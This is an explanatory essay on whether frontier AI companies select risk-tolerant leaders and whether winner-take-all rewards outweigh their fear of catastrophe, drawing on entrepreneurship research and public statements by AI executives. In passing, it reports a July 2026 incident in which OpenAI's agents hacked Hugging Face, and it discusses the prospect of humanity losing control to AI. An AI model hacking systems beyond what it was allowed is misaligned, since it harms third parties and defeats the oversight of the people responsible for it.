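# Do frontier AI companies select risk-tolerant founders, and do winner-take-all rewards outweigh their fear of catastrophe?

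## What is the worry about risk-takers running AI companies?

Frontier AI companies train AI models that are at or near the most capable of their time. Several of the people who run them have said publicly that the technology could lead to an AI catastrophe, in which advanced AI kills most or all people or humanity permanently loses control of its future. Because these leaders would share everyone else's fate, they have a survival stake, a personal interest in not dying from their own work, which seems like a strong reason to be careful. The worry is that this stake may not deter them enough, because the people who reach the top of such companies may be unusually willing to gamble, and the rewards for winning may be large enough to tempt even a cautious person.

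The worry concerns a few companies. In September 2026 Sam Altman was chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei was chief executive of Anthropic. When TIME compared the views of AI leaders in March 2025, Demis Hassabis led Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Sundar Pichai led Google, Mark Zuckerberg Meta, Satya Nadella Microsoft and Elon Musk xAI. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and left it to found Safe Superintelligence. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips the companies use, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's AI chief, are outside this group but come up often because they offer reassurance.

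### The argument from survival

In most dangerous industries, the people in charge mainly endanger others. A tobacco executive need not smoke, and a chemical company's directors can live far from the plant. Nobody can move away from an AI catastrophe, insure against it or pass the risk to someone else. According to the argument from survival, developers therefore have reason to be careful even if they are unkind, dishonest or unafraid of regulators, so long as they want themselves and their children to live. The argument also seems to hold when companies race, because a developer who wins by building a fatal system dies too.

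In August 2019, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, guessed very roughly that there was a 90 percent chance that AI systems would not drive humanity extinct by working against it, even without extra effort from the people then worried about the problem. He was speaking to AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, in an interview published as *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. Part of his reason was that extinction would be as bad for the institutions building AI as for anyone else, so they would probably be careful. He mostly doubted that competition would push companies to build stronger systems despite safety failures. He said a nuclear threat works because it hurts the other side, whereas an AI catastrophe would destroy whoever caused it. Even if the United States and China both believed that the first to arrive would win everything, he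 expected the risk of extinction to make them significantly more cautious.

But Shah's optimism depended more on his expectation that AI would improve gradually, so that systems would fail in survivable ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and that researchers would fix the causes. If AI instead went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at 70 percent or more, though he trusted that number even less than his others. A developer's desire to live helps only if there is a warning and the developer recognises it.

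LeCun was blunter, telling the BBC in June 2023, "If you realise it's not safe you just don't build it," according to NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity*. In a Twitter exchange that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Transcript and brief response to twitter conversation*, LeCun wrote that the worst that could happen was a failure to make the systems safe, in which case "we won't deploy them." One reader of Mowshowitz's post answered that "there is no threat" and "we will see the threat and stop" are different claims. Anyone who expects people to see the threat and stop should welcome measurements that detect danger and institutions that can slow a company down. People still dispute how much warning will come and how reliably a company like Meta would act on it. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that in May 2026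 LeCun still thought the fear of extinction was wrong.

Huang also argues that Nvidia has a financial reason to be careful. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports that, when asked in September 2026 why Americans should trust him on AI safety, he replied that Nvidia's success depends on deploying products safely and that its value would otherwise fall. In the same interview, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Doomsday By 2030?* (2026), he said he wanted the industry to go "as fast as we can" but never to ship unsafe products. His argument is reasonable for accidents after which customers and courts remain, such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It is much weaker for extinction, because a company can lose no more than its whole value and no customers would remain to take their business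 elsewhere. Nvidia also profits from the speed of the race, since demand for its chips has lifted its market value to $5.3 trillion.

Altman has heard the family version of this argument. *Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he's a dad now* (Smith, 2025) quotes him saying that many people were happy about his child because they thought he would make better decisions for humanity. He said he had really wanted to get it right before becoming a father, and still did. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says he hopes his interviewer doesn't let her...* (Fox News, 2026) reports that he told the podcaster Laurie Segall in 2026 that his "highest order bit", a programmer's phrase for the top priority, was not to destroy the world with AI. A chief executive can easily say this to an interviewer whether or not he acts on it, so it is weak evidence about his conduct. But it does show that he accepts the priority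 that the argument from survival depends on.

### How a wish to live can fail to produce caution

Wanting to survive gives people a reason to hold back only if they believe in the danger and think their own restraint would reduce it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that anyone who builds superhuman AI will kill everyone, and they try to explain why people are building it anyway in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe an engineer who expects everyone to die but thinks that resigning would barely change the odds, because another company would carry on. By that reasoning, the engineer might as well take the salary. Musk has given a similar reason for entering the race himself, saying that it was happening whether or not he took part and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

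Yudkowsky and Soares think this calculation explains only a little. They put more weight on how readily people believe that a dangerous thing is safe. The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, gave himself lead poisoning with the substance he was defending. Both men bore much of the danger themselves, and it did not stop them. These cases don't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the inventors who grew frightened and quit.

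Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It* that AI companies do not have "especially reckless people at the helm". They argue that founders of new companies tend to overestimate their chances because optimists are the ones who try, and that AI differs in how much harm a failure would do.

Shah's later remarks suggest a more mundane way for the argument to fail. By December 2025 he headed Google DeepMind's team for the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence, and he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that outsiders should think of AI companies as "apathetic". He meant that a model such as Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, that a change made for safety can upset the others unpredictably, and that a company can manage only a few such changes at a time. He did not mean that the companies are indifferent, and he cited DeepMind's long-standing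 safety team, which the company had no need to fund. Shah was describing his own employer, so he is well informed but has an interest in how it is seen. If he is right, a company can leave many precautions undone even if its leader badly wants to live and nobody has decided to gamble.

### The claims behind the worry

The worry about risk-takers goes beyond error or inertia and combines five claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others.

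- Risk-tolerant people enter. Founding a company means giving up a safer career for a venture that will probably fail, and people who mind uncertainty less may be likelier to do it. The claim is false if founders tolerate risk about as well as anyone else and merely expect to win.
- Success promotes the people whose gambles paid. If many people take large risks and luck decides among them, those at the top will be mostly gamblers. Investors and boards add to this when they judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decider knew at the time, a habit that psychologists call outcome bias. The claim weakens if skill explains most success, or if people grow careful once they have something to lose.
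- The private prize is convex: it rises steeply with success and cannot fall below a floor. Suppose a founder receives whatever a company is worth above $100 million. A plan that makes the company worth exactly $100 million pays the founder nothing, while a coin flip between zero and $200 million pays $50 million on average, although the company's average value is the same. The claim fails for leaders who hold no such stake, or for whom more money and power would change little.
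- The loss is shared. Developers who weigh only their own deaths leave out everybody else's, so they may accept a chance of catastrophe that the public would refuse. The more a leader cares about other people, the less this matters.
- Being behind raises risk-taking further. In a winner-take-all tournament, a contest that gives most of the reward to whoever finishes first, a competitor who would lose by playing safe gives up little by gambling. This needs a finish line, or at least a belief in one. Shah told AI Impacts that he saw no discrete point at which anyone could declare the race won, and expected power to shift continuously between rivals.

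Someone can reject several of these claims and still have reason to worry. Even if founders are cautious, a gamble could be worth taking when the rewards rise more than proportionally with success and others share the losses. Whether any prize can outweigh the gambler's own death depends on the size of the payoffs and the odds.

### Four things that look like taking risks

People can accept a dangerous bet for different reasons, even if they all look like risk-takers from outside. Risk tolerance is how much uncertainty a person will accept for a given expected gain when they know the odds. Risk perception is how likely they think the bad outcome is. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain, and overconfidence means overrating one's own ability, knowledge or chance of success.

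Suppose a host pays $150 to anyone who solves a puzzle within ten minutes and collects $100 from anyone who fails. Half of past contestants solved it. For a typical contestant, the bet is worth an average of 0.5 × $150 − 0.5 × $100 = $25.

Ana and Ben both accept the bet. Ana thinks her chance of winning is one half, and an expected gain of $25 is enough for her to take the risk. Ben dislikes risk and would turn down a coin flip with the same stakes, but he is sure he is good at puzzles. He puts his chance of winning at 80 percent, which makes his expected gain $100. Ana is risk-tolerant, and if Ben's real chance is one half, he is overconfident.

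Carla and Dev both refuse, Carla because of loss aversion and Dev because of how he perceives the risk. Carla agrees that the chance of success is one half but feels every dollar lost as if it were two, so for her the sum is 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 200, or minus $25. Dev weighs gains and losses equally but thinks he would fail seven times in ten, so his sum is 0.3 × 150 − 0.7 × 100, which is also minus $25.

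If Ben saw a record of his own attempts at such puzzles, half of them failures, he would withdraw, but Ana would learn nothing new from hers. In the same way, good evidence of danger could stop an overconfident AI leader, while a leader who already accepts the odds and likes the bet would carry on until somebody changed the terms or took the decision away.

AI leaders give very different estimates of the risk. Huang told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, and someone who believes that has no need to weigh his own survival over that period. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10 and 25 percent, so a belief that the risk is low cannot explain why he continues. He might tolerate high risk, want the rewards of winning, or think that others would build the technology less safely. In If Anyone Builds It,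 Yudkowsky and Soares raise another possibility, that people can state the probability of a disaster without expecting, in any way that guides their behaviour, that it will happen to them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, claimed instead that developers "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He worked among such people, but working with people does not reliably reveal their private convictions.

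### Selection and incentive

The five claims involve two kinds of explanation, selection effects and incentives. A selection effect is a difference between a group and everyone else that comes from who enters or rises in the group. An incentive acts on whoever holds the position. To separate the two, one can imagine replacing every chief executive of a frontier AI company with a competent person drawn at random. If the companies became more careful, selection would explain the earlier risk-taking. If the newcomers soon behaved as their predecessors did, incentives would explain it. The claims about entry and promotion concern selection, while the convex prize, the shared loss and the pressure on a trailing competitor are incentives.

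If the problem is that companies select risk-takers, the remedy is to change who decides. Boards can look for people who turned down bad bets as well as people who won them, share dangerous decisions among people with different temperaments, and keep the power to dismiss a leader. If the problem is incentives, dismissal achieves little, because even a more cautious successor would have the same potential reward and the same rivals. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told TIME that AI teams had several times cut corners and skipped steps to beat a competitor to launch day. Liability, limits on the reward, or rules that bind every competitor would change the leader's incentives, though they would do less to restrain someone who enjoys the gamble for its own sake.

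In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman, citing a lack of confidence in his leadership and concerns that included the company's safety processes. Smith recounts that he was back in less than a week, after an outcry from employees and investors, and that a later investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The board may have misjudged him. But many of the people who demanded his return had a financial stake in the company, so removing even one leader meant overcoming their incentives too.

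## Are entrepreneurs more willing to take risks than other people?

Economists have a simple theory of why entrepreneurs would be more willing to take risks. In *A General Equilibrium Entrepreneurial Theory of Firm Formation Based on Risk Aversion* (1979), Richard Kihlstrom and Jean-Jacques Laffont modelled an economy in which everyone has the same skills and chooses between a safe wage and the uncertain profit of running a firm. People differ in risk aversion, which is how much expected income they would give up to avoid uncertainty. In the model, the less risk-averse people become entrepreneurs and employ the rest.

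Suppose a firm has an equal chance of earning its owner $120,000 or nothing in a year, an average of $60,000. Maya would give up that gamble for a guaranteed $50,000 or more, and Noor for $35,000 or more. If jobs pay $40,000, Maya starts a firm and Noor takes a job. If too many people wanted to start firms, employers would compete for the remaining workers, and wages would rise until the more cautious founders took jobs. Whatever the final wage, the owners are the people who mind risk least.

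The prediction depends on people being equally skilled. If they also differ in ability, confidence or dislike of taking orders, a cautious person might start a firm when a bolder one doesn't. Researchers have therefore tried to measure directly whether entrepreneurs are more willing to take risks, and for decades they disagreed about the answer.

### A dispute that turned on the test

Many of the psychological studies compare entrepreneurs with managers, who do similar work without owning the firm. In a 2001 meta-analysis, Stewart and Roth pooled 12 such studies published between 1980 and 1999. They concluded that entrepreneurs were more inclined to take risks than managers, especially entrepreneurs who wanted their firms to grow. In *Risk propensity differences between managers and entrepreneurs*, Miner and Raju (2004) brought in 14 studies that the first analysis had not included and found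 that entrepreneurs avoided risk more than managers did. They considered the question still open.

In *Data quality affects meta-analytic conclusions*, Stewart and Roth (2004) replied that some of the added results measured something other than risk-taking and others came from samples that were not independent of one another. When they corrected for such problems, the pooled evidence again showed entrepreneurs as the more risk-prone group. But the result depended on the test. Entrepreneurs scored 0.31 standard deviations above managers on objective tests but 0.35 below them on the Miner Sentence Completion Scale, in which people finish incomplete sentences and a scorer interprets the endings.

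A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If managers averaged 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, entrepreneurs would average about 53 on the objective tests and 46.5 on the sentence test. The two results differ by 0.66 standard deviations, roughly twice the gap between entrepreneurs and managers on either kind of test. Combining more studies of both kinds could not settle the question, because the overall result would depend on how many of each kind were included.

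### What people say and what they choose

A questionnaire asks people how much they like risk without defining the word, so one person may think of gambling and another of bankruptcy. A hypothetical choice specifies the odds and the sums, but people lose nothing by answering carelessly. A paid gamble involves real money, though rarely enough to matter much to a business owner.

*Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty* (Holm, Opper and Nee, 2013) lists 18 earlier comparisons of risk attitudes. Entrepreneurs appeared more willing to take risks than other people in 11 of the 13 surveys and in none of the five experiments. The experiments are weak evidence against the survey respondents' descriptions of themselves, because each included only 15 to 42 entrepreneurs. If entrepreneurs really differed from other people by 0.3 standard deviations, even the experiment most likely to detect the difference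 would have had only about a one-in-three chance of doing so at the usual threshold for statistical significance. There would have been about a one-in-five chance that all five missed it.

People starting businesses sometimes choose less risk than others when asked about hypothetical ventures. *The myth of the risk-tolerant entrepreneur* (Xu and Ruef, 2004) used a survey that recruited Americans starting businesses by phone between 1998 and 2000. The survey asked 830 of them and 431 other people to choose among three imaginary ventures: a 20 percent chance of $5 million, a 50 percent chance of $2 million, or an 80 percent chance of $1.25 million. All three are worth $1 million on average and differ only in risk. Among the 713 people with complete answers, those starting businesses had about 1.4 times the odds of preferring a safer venture, after adjusting for age, sex, wealth and other characteristics.

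Xu and Ruef suggest that many founders want independence or to fulfil a personal vision more than they want wealth. These founders need their firm to survive, which a reckless bet would endanger. This fits the survey, in which people starting businesses ranked both motives well above money. The explanation would fit an AI founder less well if the vision itself required a very large bet.

The most useful comparison comes from Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag (2014), who asked the same people both kinds of question in *Risk, Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship*. They recruited 910 Dutch entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 other employees. Participants chose between a coin flip for €300 or nothing and a sure sum that rose in steps from €25 to €250. Someone indifferent to risk would switch to the sure sum at €150, and someone averse to risk would switch sooner. Later in the same session, participants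 rated their own willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In another task, they chose between nothing and a coin flip that would win €6 or lose an amount between €1 and €10. The researchers paid 26 of the 2,288 participants according to their choices, and nobody knew beforehand who would be paid.

The table shows how many standard deviations bolder entrepreneurs were than each of the other groups, calculated from the average scores that Koudstaal and colleagues reported.

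| Measure | Compared with managers | Compared with employees |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Paid gamble with gains only | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Paid gamble with a possible loss | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Entrepreneurs rated their own willingness to take risks much higher than managers rated theirs, but the two groups behaved almost the same in the paid gamble for gains, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups accepted more risk than employees did. A study that compared entrepreneurs only with employees would therefore have made this risk tolerance look specific to entrepreneurs, when managers share it. On average, all three groups valued the €300 coin flip below its expected value of €150, with entrepreneurs and managers valuing it at between €125 and €150 and employees at between €100 and €125.

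People who rated themselves more willing to take risks were less averse to risk in the economists' narrow sense. They also minded losses and unknown odds less, so the everyday word "risk" covers several attitudes at once. Still, the self-ratings were only weakly correlated with choices in the paid gamble (0.17, where 1 would mean perfect agreement).

Paid gambles with known odds are an imperfect test of founders, who never know the odds of their ventures in advance. Koudstaal and colleagues and Holm and colleagues also tested gambles with unknown odds, and neither team found entrepreneurs more tolerant of them when they compared people of similar background.

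### Losses, rivals and long shots

The Dutch entrepreneurs differed from managers in minding losses less. On average they gave a loss 1.11 times the weight of an equal gain, against 1.18 for managers and 1.23 for employees. These differences are small next to the loss aversion of Carla, the contestant in the puzzle example, who felt every lost dollar as two. The stakes were also low, because anyone the researchers paid received at least €100 from an earlier part of the session and so went home with at least €90. This tells us little about how somebody would feel about losing a company they had spent ten years building.

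Koudstaal and colleagues could not tell whether people who mind losses less become entrepreneurs or whether running a business makes people mind losses less. They note that organisations may also make managers more afraid of losses by blaming them for losses more than rewarding them for gains. If so, some of the gap between managers and entrepreneurs would close when a manager became a founder, and that part would reflect incentives more than selection.

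Holm and colleagues studied owners of larger firms. They drew 700 chief executives at random from company registers in China's Yangzi delta, and 200 ordinary residents of similar age and sex from household registers. The firms averaged 130 employees, and 78 percent of the chief executives had founded or co-founded theirs. Participants earned an average of ¥289 (about $42) for 25 minutes of choices, about half a day's income for the median chief executive. In one task, they chose between a gamble with similar prizes, ¥300 or ¥240, and one with very different prizes, ¥580 or ¥15, as the chance of the higher prize rose in ten steps. Someone indifferent to risk would switch to the wider gamble at the fifth step. The chief executives switched at 5.98 on average and the residents at 5.77, so the executives were, if anything, slightly more cautious, although the difference was not statistically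 significant.

The chief executives were more willing to compete than the residents, however. Before a trivia quiz, participants could choose a fixed rate for each correct answer or a contest against three others that paid ¥50 per correct answer to the winner and ¥5 to a loser. The executives would give up a higher fixed rate to compete. The raw difference was statistically borderline, but the evidence for it was stronger after the researchers controlled for income, education and family background. Confidence doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the executives expected 48.1 percent of other people to beat them and the residents expected 48.9 percent. Holm and colleagues infer that the executives liked competition for its own sake. When the contest was against a single rival, the two groups did not differ reliably.

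The executives were also more willing to let an anonymous stranger decide their payment instead of entering a lottery with known odds. Their years in business made little difference to any of these choices, so Holm and colleagues think competitive and trusting people become entrepreneurs, rather than learning these traits through experience. For AI companies, the taste for competition may matter more than the result about gambling. A leader could dislike risk as much as anyone and still enter a race against several rivals because winning appeals to them.

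The sample closest to technology founders comes from the United States, where Kerr, Kerr and Dalton (2019), in *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members*, surveyed tenants of CIC, an innovation and co-working centre that started beside the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Startups there had raised more than $7 billion in venture capital since 2001. Of the 999 people in the main analysis, about 185 were founders. The others were leaders who had not founded their firm, employees with patents, and employees without. Respondents rated their taste for risk in general and in money matters. They also chose between a sure $5 gift card and a draw for a $2,000 one. The draw's expected value was about $2, which implies odds of roughly one in a thousand, so entrants gave up about $3 in expected value.

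Founders were 22 to 41 percent more risk-tolerant than employees without patents, depending on the measure. Leaders who had not founded their firm were 13 to 24 percent more risk-tolerant than those employees, and employees with patents were 5 to 16 percent more. Founders who had started several ventures reported more risk tolerance than first-time founders. The gap between founders and other leaders was weakest for the draw, the only measure of actual behavior. Kerr and colleagues suspect that some founders describe themselves as bold because entrepreneurs are expected to be.

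The draw resembles a venture-backed startup more than a coin flip does, because it offers a small chance of a very large prize. But people who would risk $5 on a long shot might not risk a career, and 59 percent of those who rated their own taste for risk at seven out of ten or lower also entered the draw.

### Do bolder founders do better?

In *Risk Tolerance and Entrepreneurship* (2014), Hans Hvide and Georgios Panos used investment records for about 400,000 Norwegians and took owning shares as a sign of risk tolerance. Shareholders were about 50 percent more likely to start a firm later, but their firms had about 25 percent lower sales and a 15 percent lower return on assets than those of other founders. Because they bought shares before starting firms, running a firm cannot have caused their risk tolerance. Owning shares is an imperfect sign of risk tolerance, though, because wealth and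 financial knowledge also lead people to invest.

The poorer results of risk-tolerant founders make sense if people start firms only when an idea looks good enough to outweigh their discomfort with risk. A bold person would then go ahead with a weaker idea than a cautious person would.

Risk-taking may help at other stages of a firm's life. *Explaining Entrepreneurial Status and Success from Personality* finds that the traits linked to success change as a venture ages. It recommends looking for a strong need for autonomy in the person running a young venture, and putting more weight on risk-taking, innovativeness and the need for achievement once the venture has matured.

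If bold founders do worse on average, competition should reduce their numbers. Holm and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why the chief executives they studied, who had all survived at least three years in business, looked no bolder than their neighbours. Even with a lower average return, though, a group of bold founders may produce more enormous successes as well as more failures.

### A small average gap among extreme people

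Frontier AI companies have few founders, and the concern is that these founders are unusually tolerant of risk, so the average entrepreneur may be a poor guide to them. A small difference in average risk tolerance between entrepreneurs and other people can mean a large difference in the proportion who are extremely risk-tolerant.

Suppose risk tolerance is normally distributed with equal spread in two groups, and one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher. The groups would be hard to tell apart in everyday life. If one person were picked at random from each, the one from the bolder group would be more risk-tolerant only 58 percent of the time. But about 4.5 percent of the bolder group would be more than two standard deviations above the cautious group's average, compared with about 2.3 percent of the cautious group. At three standard deviations above that same average, the bolder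 group's share would be about 2.6 times as large.

The result depends heavily on the size of the gap assumed at the start. The objective tests found a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations, which is also about what Dutch entrepreneurs believed about themselves. In the paid gamble, the gap between entrepreneurs and managers was only 0.05, which would raise the share of people more than two standard deviations above the mean from 2.3 to just 2.6 percent.

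It also depends on the two groups' scores being equally spread. If the bolder group's scores varied only 0.8 times as much as the cautious group's, just 1.7 percent of them would exceed the two-standard-deviation threshold, fewer than in the cautious group, despite the higher average. The spreads could realistically differ this much. In the Chinese choice between two gambles, the standard deviation of the chief executives' answers was 1.69, against 2.36 for the residents. Entrepreneurs there may have varied less because neither very timid nor very reckless people keep a firm going for years.

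### From small businesses to frontier AI companies

These samples contain few people who resemble Sam Altman or Dario Amodei. Of the Dutch entrepreneurs, 43 percent had at most one full-time employee, and the typical income was between €50,000 and €75,000 a year. The Chinese executives made textiles, machinery, car parts, medicines and electronics. Anyone who wants to train a frontier model must raise billions of dollars from investors and recruit scarce researchers, so founders are selected again after they decide to start a company. Investors may prefer the boldest applicants or those who seem dependable, and we can't tell which from a study of shop owners.

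The Dutch data hint that more ambitious founders are more willing to take risks. Entrepreneurs whose firms were incorporated, which excludes most people working for themselves alone, were less risk-averse in the paid gamble than managers. However, Koudstaal and colleagues found no reliable difference in risk aversion between these owners and hired chief executives. The owners were less averse only to losses. The sample had only 66 chief executives, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

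The comparison with hired executives matters because a board that dismissed a founder would appoint someone more like Sundar Pichai or Satya Nadella, neither of whom founded the company he leads, than a randomly chosen employee. The CIC survey placed such leaders between founders and ordinary employees in risk tolerance. On this evidence, replacing a founder with a professional would probably make the leadership somewhat more cautious, but much less so than a comparison with the public would suggest.

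Founding a company is also a smaller personal risk for people who are already rich or could easily get another well-paid job. A Dutch owner whose business fails may lose their livelihood. Elon Musk was already a billionaire when he started xAI and could lose his whole stake in it without hardship, so his decision to found it is little evidence of his willingness to risk losses that would hurt him.

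The experiments also did not ask participants to gamble with other people's safety, although an AI catastrophe would mostly harm others. Xu and Ruef studied only monetary risk-taking, which earlier work by psychologists, cited in their paper, separates from physical, ethical and social risk-taking. A person who doesn't mind losing €10 may still be careful about their own life.

Research on more comparable founders has mostly measured personality. *The impact of founder personalities on startup success* covers 21,187 startups around the world and reports that founders differ from the general population. Successful founders stood out for their openness to adventure (a preference for variety, novelty and starting new things), lower modesty and higher activity. The analysis found six personality types among founders rather than one. Enjoying novelty may well go with tolerating risk, but someone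 can enjoy starting new projects and still be cautious about losing money.

*Seeing Differently, Acting Differently* (2002), an experiment, compared some of America's most successful entrepreneurs with managers of large companies. Differences in willingness to take risks influenced which ventures people chose, but the two groups also perceived a venture's risk and potential differently. Some of successful founders' apparent risk tolerance may therefore come from judging the risk differently.

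## Do founders love risk, or do they expect to win?

A founder who stakes everything on a company may resemble Ana in the puzzle example, who knew the odds and accepted them, or Ben, who disliked risk but overestimated his chances. Better evidence about the odds would deter only a founder like Ben, so it matters how accurately founders judge their chances.

### How founders rate their own chances

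Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 people who had recently become business owners. Of these, 81 percent gave themselves at least seven chances in ten of succeeding, and a third said they were certain to succeed. Only 39 percent thought other businesses like theirs had odds that good. Poorly prepared owners were about as hopeful as well-prepared ones.

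The owners had already committed themselves when they answered, and people tend to speak well of a large choice they have just made. So the survey can't separate the confidence that led them to start a business from the confidence that grew afterwards.

Busenitz and Barney (1997), in *Differences between entrepreneurs and managers in large organizations*, asked 124 founders and 95 managers factual questions unrelated to their own firms. Each question had two possible answers, and respondents said how sure they were of each choice. The founders overestimated their accuracy more than the managers did, and were more willing to draw general conclusions from a few cases.

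Managers are overconfident too. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites a study of finance chiefs at American corporations, who gave ranges they were 80 percent sure would contain the next year's return on the S&P 500. The ranges contained the actual return only 33 percent of the time. Share returns are public, so these executives could have checked their earlier guesses and widened the next ones. A board that replaced a founder with a professional manager might get someone less overconfident, but it shouldn't expect someone who judges the odds reliably.

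### An experiment that separated skill from luck

Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, used a laboratory market to test whether overconfidence makes people lose money. In each round, a dozen or so participants decided separately whether to enter. The market had a capacity, such as four firms. The four highest-ranked entrants shared $50, with more going to the higher ranks, and every other entrant lost $10. People who stayed out neither won nor lost. If nine people entered a market for four, the five losers lost $50 in total, which equalled the winners' gains. A tenth entrant would put the group at a loss.

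In some rounds, a random draw set the ranks. In others, the ranks depended on how well participants did at puzzles or trivia, which they attempted only after deciding whether to enter. The prizes and penalties were the same in both kinds of round, so if people entered only because they liked risk, they should have entered about as often when skill decided the ranks as when luck did.

More people entered when skill rather than luck determined their rank, and the entrants earned less as a group. The effect was largest when Camerer and Lovallo had told volunteers in advance that their earnings would depend on skill. In those sessions, the entrants together lost money in most of the rounds ranked by skill but usually made money in the rounds ranked by luck.

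The volunteers in Camerer and Lovallo's experiment seem to have overlooked that everyone else in the room had also signed up because they thought they were good at trivia, an error Camerer and Lovallo called reference group neglect. The participants forecast fairly accurately how many people would enter each round, so they had not simply failed to foresee a crowd. Many apparently expected the average entrant to lose but thought they would be an exception. A founder who thinks this way can agree that most startups fail and still carry on, so evidence about her own past performance would be more useful to her than general statistics.

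People are more overconfident about some things than others. In *Overconfidence*, Collins describes a 2007 experiment by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered an industry that looked easy to compete in, and too few entered one that looked hard. A possible reason, from other research on hard tasks, is that people overestimate how well they will do but overestimate everyone else even more, so they expect to rank low.

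Grieco and Hogarth offer an explanation of excess entry that doesn't require overconfidence. People often avoid bets with unknown odds, but they seek them out when the uncertainty concerns something they feel competent in. A football fan who gives her team an even chance may prefer betting on the match to betting on a coin toss. Their experiment supported this explanation, although it also found reference group neglect. If they are right, correcting a founder's estimate of the odds may change her decision less than one would hope, because she is partly drawn to betting in her own field.

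### How much a startup is worth to the person who starts it

*The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) covers about 20 years of American companies funded by venture capital, which is money that professional investors put into young firms in exchange for shares. Founders received an average of $5.8 million when their company was sold or listed on a stock exchange, but almost three-quarters received nothing at that point, and a few received more than a billion dollars. Founders also accepted salaries below what they could have earned elsewhere.

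Hall and Woodward calculated the certain sum that a founder's gamble is worth to a person with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of two. Such a person would be equally willing to accept or refuse a coin flip that either doubled her wealth or took away a third of it, so she is cautious but not unusually timid. They found that the gamble was worth only slightly more than nothing to her at launch.

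A simplified example shows how a gamble that pays $5.8 million on average can be worth so little to a founder. Suppose she has savings of $200,000, a three-in-four chance of winning nothing and a one-in-four chance of winning $23.2 million. For a person with a risk-aversion coefficient of two, economists score each level of wealth W as −1/W. With wealth in millions, the gamble scores 0.75 × (−1/0.2) + 0.25 × (−1/23.4), or about −3.76. A guaranteed $266,000 has the same score, so the gamble is worth about $66,000 to her on top of her savings. A few years on a reduced salary could easily cost her more than that. Even an infinite prize would raise the gamble's value only to about $67,000, because she would still have a three-in-four chance of ending up with only her savings.

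The same person, with the same aversion to risk, would find the gamble much more attractive if she were richer or more optimistic. With savings of $10 million, she would value it at about $2.1 million. If she had savings of $200,000 but believed she had a 70 percent chance of the $23.2 million, she would value it at about $454,000. Most of Cooper's owners gave themselves at least that high a chance of success.

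In an earlier version of their study, which put the average payoff at $4.4 million, Hall and Woodward estimated that founders this cautious would be better off in a salaried job if they had less than $700,000. They concluded that startups attract people who are less averse to risk, have more money, prefer running a company to being an employee or are optimistic about their products. We can't tell these explanations apart from founders' payoffs alone. For the head of a frontier AI company, wealth is an obvious possible explanation.

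Ordinary business owners seem to accept a poor bargain too. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen (2002), in *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment*, estimated the returns on all privately held American companies. Between 1989 and 1998, the average return was no higher than that on publicly traded shares, which anyone could have bought with much less risk. About three-quarters of the wealth in private companies belonged to households that had at least half of their net worth invested in them. Households with a business of their own kept, on average, more than 70 percent of their private holdings in one company that they helped to run, and only about 34 percent of private firms survived their first ten years.

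Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen's rough estimate was that an extra return of 10 percentage points a year should persuade a moderately cautious person to concentrate so much money in one firm. If public shares returned 10 percent a year, $100,000 would grow to about $259,000 in ten years, while the same sum in a private firm would need to grow to an average of about $619,000. The five explanations they consider are risk tolerance, further financial benefits, the pleasure of running a business, a liking for small chances of very large gains, and overoptimism.

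However, the 1990s were an unusually good decade for public shares. Kartashova (2014), in *Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited*, applied the same method to later surveys and found that private firms returned much more than public shares between 1999 and 2007. Their returns were much closer between 2008 and 2010. So founders did not always accept a poor average return, although most still had a great deal of money in one firm. The data also provide little evidence about technology companies, because the median firm had two employees and venture capital made up less than 1 percent of the total.

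### Failed founders can go back to work

These studies may overstate how much founders risk, because someone whose company fails can usually get a job. In *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, Manso (2016) argues that earlier comparisons between founders and employees were biased because they left out the value of being able to try an idea and drop it.

Suppose a job pays $60,000 a year, while a new business has a one-in-four chance of paying its owner $120,000 a year and a three-in-four chance of paying $30,000. The business pays less on average, $52,500 a year, but an owner who learns after two years that hers is the low-paying kind can return to the job. Over 20 years, the job pays $1.2 million. Starting the business pays $2.4 million if it goes well and $1.14 million if it doesn't, an average of about $1.46 million. She risks losing $60,000 for a one-in-four chance of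 gaining $1.2 million, which would appeal to many cautious people who judge the odds correctly.

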